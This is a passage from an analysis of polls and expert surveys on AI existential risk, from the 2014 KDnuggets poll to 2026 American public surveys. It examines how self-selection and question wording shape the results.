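Self-selection distorts a poll more when someone recruits voters. In 2017 a user of one analytics product noticed that the product had only one vote in KDnuggets' annual software poll, and openly suggested on its forum that the community vote for it. The software poll was large enough that a few such votes would have made little difference. The 2017 poll on AI and society was smaller, and 50 recruits voting "worse" would have raised that answer from 14% to about 21%.

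Companies had less reason to manipulate the December 2014 poll, since they couldn't use the result in an advertisement. Self-selection is the bigger worry. People whom Hawking had alarmed and people tired of hearing about killer robots both had more reason to vote than people with no opinion, and it is hard to guess which of these two groups was larger.

The method also had advantages. KDnuggets polled its readers ten days after Hawking's BBC interview, more than three months before Monmouth's interviewers began telephoning people. It reached people whom surveys of AI researchers mostly missed. Those surveys went to heavily cited authors, fellows of learned societies and people at specialist conferences, while KDnuggets' readers were mostly analysts who used machine learning at work. A reader poll can also show that an opinion exists, though not how common it is. In 2009, 63 KDnuggets voters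 thought that machines would become smarter than humans and that we couldn't control it, so not all data miners dismissed the idea.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In about 1972, long before KDnuggets existed, the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in Britain and America. Of those who answered a question on the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half considered the risk negligible and most of the others considered it substantial.

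Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, cite Michie's poll as a forerunner of their own, carried out in 2012 and 2013, partly for Bostrom's book. They emailed four groups of people, sending most of them a personal link to make it hard for outsiders to vote, and 170 of the 549 people replied. In one question, they asked respondents to assume that a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person would exist at some point, and to divide 100% between five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

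| Group | Replies | Response rate | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| All | 170 | 31% | 18% |

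The overall 18% is the average of the probabilities that experts gave for a catastrophe. We can infer almost nothing from it about the share of experts who expected one, because the average would be the same if everybody had answered 18% or if 18% of them had been certain of catastrophe and the rest had thought it impossible.

The average also depends heavily on who replied. The people from the AGI conferences were the most worried, and they supplied 42% of the replies. They had just attended events that Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted, which probably helps explain why so many of them answered. Weighting the four groups equally would reduce the average from 18% to 14%. The Greek researchers and most-cited authors together averaged about 7%.

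Self-selection was a problem here too. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, told the pollsters, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." If many sceptics felt the same way, the survey would make AI researchers look more excited about advanced AI, or more afraid of it, than they were. To check, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, but only three then did. Those three didn't expect human-level machines particularly late, though three people can't settle much. Still, Müller and Bostrom knew whom they had invited and how many had not replied, so they could calculate a response rate, which KDnuggets could not do.

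Oren Etzioni, one of the sceptics whom insideBIGDATA quoted, objected to the way Bostrom used expert opinion and organized a survey of his own. In March 2016 AAAI, a society of AI researchers, sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, people with long records of important work in the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never". Etzioni considered anything more than 25 years away beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded in MIT Technology Review that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity.

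Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that he had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell, who had written with Hawking in 2014, was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", yet he was plainly worried. Bostrom also expected a long wait and was worried. Dafoe and Russell added that more than half of the most-cited authors in that survey had put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or higher. That group had only 29 people, and "on balance bad" covers outcomes far short of catastrophe, but the question was at least about harm.

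Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he maintained that his article had offered "unique data" on the risk of AI. The data were about dates, and Dafoe and Russell were right that you can't tell whether people are worried from when they expect something to happen. Most people who worry about climate change, for example, expect the worst of it decades from now.

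The informal email survey by the University of Georgia's Institute for Artificial Intelligence asked about the threat directly and is the survey from the period most similar to the KDnuggets poll. In it, 32% of respondents expected AI to become a significant threat to human existence.

Yet 93% of the respondents thought that AI would ultimately benefit society. If everybody answered both questions, at least a quarter of them must have held both opinions, since 32% and 93% add up to 125%. The two opinions are compatible, because even a small chance of disaster can count as a threat. So some of the people who voted "yes" on KDnuggets may not have been pessimists about AI.

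### The American public in 2014 and 2015

In December 2014, YouGov asked Americans whether they agreed with Hawking. YouGov's *Four out of ten under-30s think that artificial intelligence will probably lead* reports that 27% thought AI would probably lead to the end of humanity, while 50% thought it probably would not. It also reports that 78% expected scientists to develop full artificial intelligence some day.

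The Monmouth University Polling Institute interviewed a random sample of 1,005 adults by telephone between 30 March and 2 April 2015. It found that 44% were worried about artificial intelligence threatening the human race's existence (16% very worried and 28% somewhat worried), with a margin of error of 3.1 points. This doesn't contradict the YouGov poll, because somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 10% has good reason to worry about it but should still tell YouGov that it probably won't happen.

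The YouGov and Monmouth polls differ on age. YouGov found that 38% of people under 30 expected AI to end the human race, compared with 17% of those over 65. In Monmouth's poll, the oldest group was slightly more worried than the youngest, at 49% to 42%. Older people may be quicker to worry about things they consider improbable, or the difference may come from the samples.

In Monmouth's poll, 28% of college graduates were worried, compared with 54% of people who had not gone beyond high school. Worry was also less common among people who relied on technology a great deal (36%) than among those who didn't rely on it at all (56%). KDnuggets' readers were mostly educated people who worked with computers all day, so if they followed this pattern, they would have worried less about extinction than the average American. But having heard a lot about AI made almost no difference to how many people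 worried, so the pattern may have little to do with understanding the technology.

### Likely, concerned or most worried

In 2025 YouGov asked Americans about AI and human extinction in three ways. YouGov (2025) asked in June how concerned they were, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave them a list of possible causes of extinction in August, and Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked in October how likely they thought AI was to cause extinction.

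| Month | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June | How concerned are you about AI causing the end of the human race? | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
| August | Which of these are most likely to cause human extinction? (up to three) | 16% chose robots or AI |
| October | How likely is it that AI will destroy humanity at some point? | 53% very or somewhat likely |

Opinion can't have moved this much between June and October. The August figure is low because respondents had to weigh AI against other disasters, and 55% chose nuclear war. A person might be seriously concerned about AI and still think war, climate change and a pandemic are more likely to wipe out humanity.

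The October figure is harder to explain, because anyone who thinks AI is likely to destroy humanity ought to be concerned about it. One reason may be that the October results contain no "not sure" answers, so everyone is counted as thinking it either likely or unlikely. When YouGov asked in early 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, 41% were concerned, 45% were not, and 14% gave neither answer. Excluding that 14% would raise the concerned share to 48%.

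Many of the October respondents also seem to have used "somewhat likely" to mean little more than "possible". Only 20% called the destruction of humanity very likely, and 47% said in the same survey that AI's overall effect on humanity would be mostly negative. So at least 6% of the sample said AI was likely to destroy humanity but did not expect its effect to be mostly negative, and those two answers are hard to reconcile if "likely" meant "probable". Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* (2025) nevertheless said that most Americans think AI "will destroy humanity one day".

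Researchers seem at first to hold nearly the opposite view. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 of them, in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" They answered in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 answers into topics by hand. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, subtitled "Our survey suggests not", reports that 3.4% mentioned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse and 8.8% for misinformation.

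The survey shows only that few researchers put extinction first, which doesn't support that answer. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of human extinction, and is certain that criminals will use AI for fraud, could sensibly name the fraud. The 3.4% also excludes a separate topic, "alignment and control" (whether advanced AI will do what people want), which 4.0% mentioned. Some answers fell under several topics, so the share who mentioned at least one of these two is between 4.0% and 7.4%. That is still small, and Karanam is right that most researchers had more immediate concerns.

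By comparison, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The question, as Roser quotes it, was "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" A person can be somewhat concerned about many things that could potentially happen. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, remarked that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others, which is also the concern researchers mentioned most. We can therefore learn very little from the gap between 3% and 73% about how far researchers and the public disagree. Measuring that would require asking both groups the same question.

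Similar wording makes comparisons over time more reliable. Monmouth's question in 2015 was close to Quinnipiac's in 2026, and both pollsters telephoned random samples. The share of Americans who were worried or concerned rose from 44% to 73%. "Concerned" is slightly milder than "worried", which may explain some of the increase, but probably not most of it. The recent part of the rise seems to have differed by political ideology. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but hardly changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%.

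Some results hold up under any reasonable wording. Roser compared five American surveys from 2026 on general attitudes to AI, all with probability samples, and each found more negative than positive views. The size of the positive minority depended on the answer options. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, which 37% did, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34% said more good. The negative shares were much closer, at 52% for Pew and 55% for Quinnipiac. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) puts the share who were more concerned than excited at 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, so nearly all of the increase came in 2023, when it reached 52%.

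The same wording can get very different results from different groups. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two surveys that used this sentence. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters in July 2023, 70% agreed, but among 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024 about 40% did. The students were young, highly educated and all at one university, and KDnuggets' readers were at least as unusual a group. Even a perfect random sample of KDnuggets readers in December 2014 might have differed from the American public just as much.
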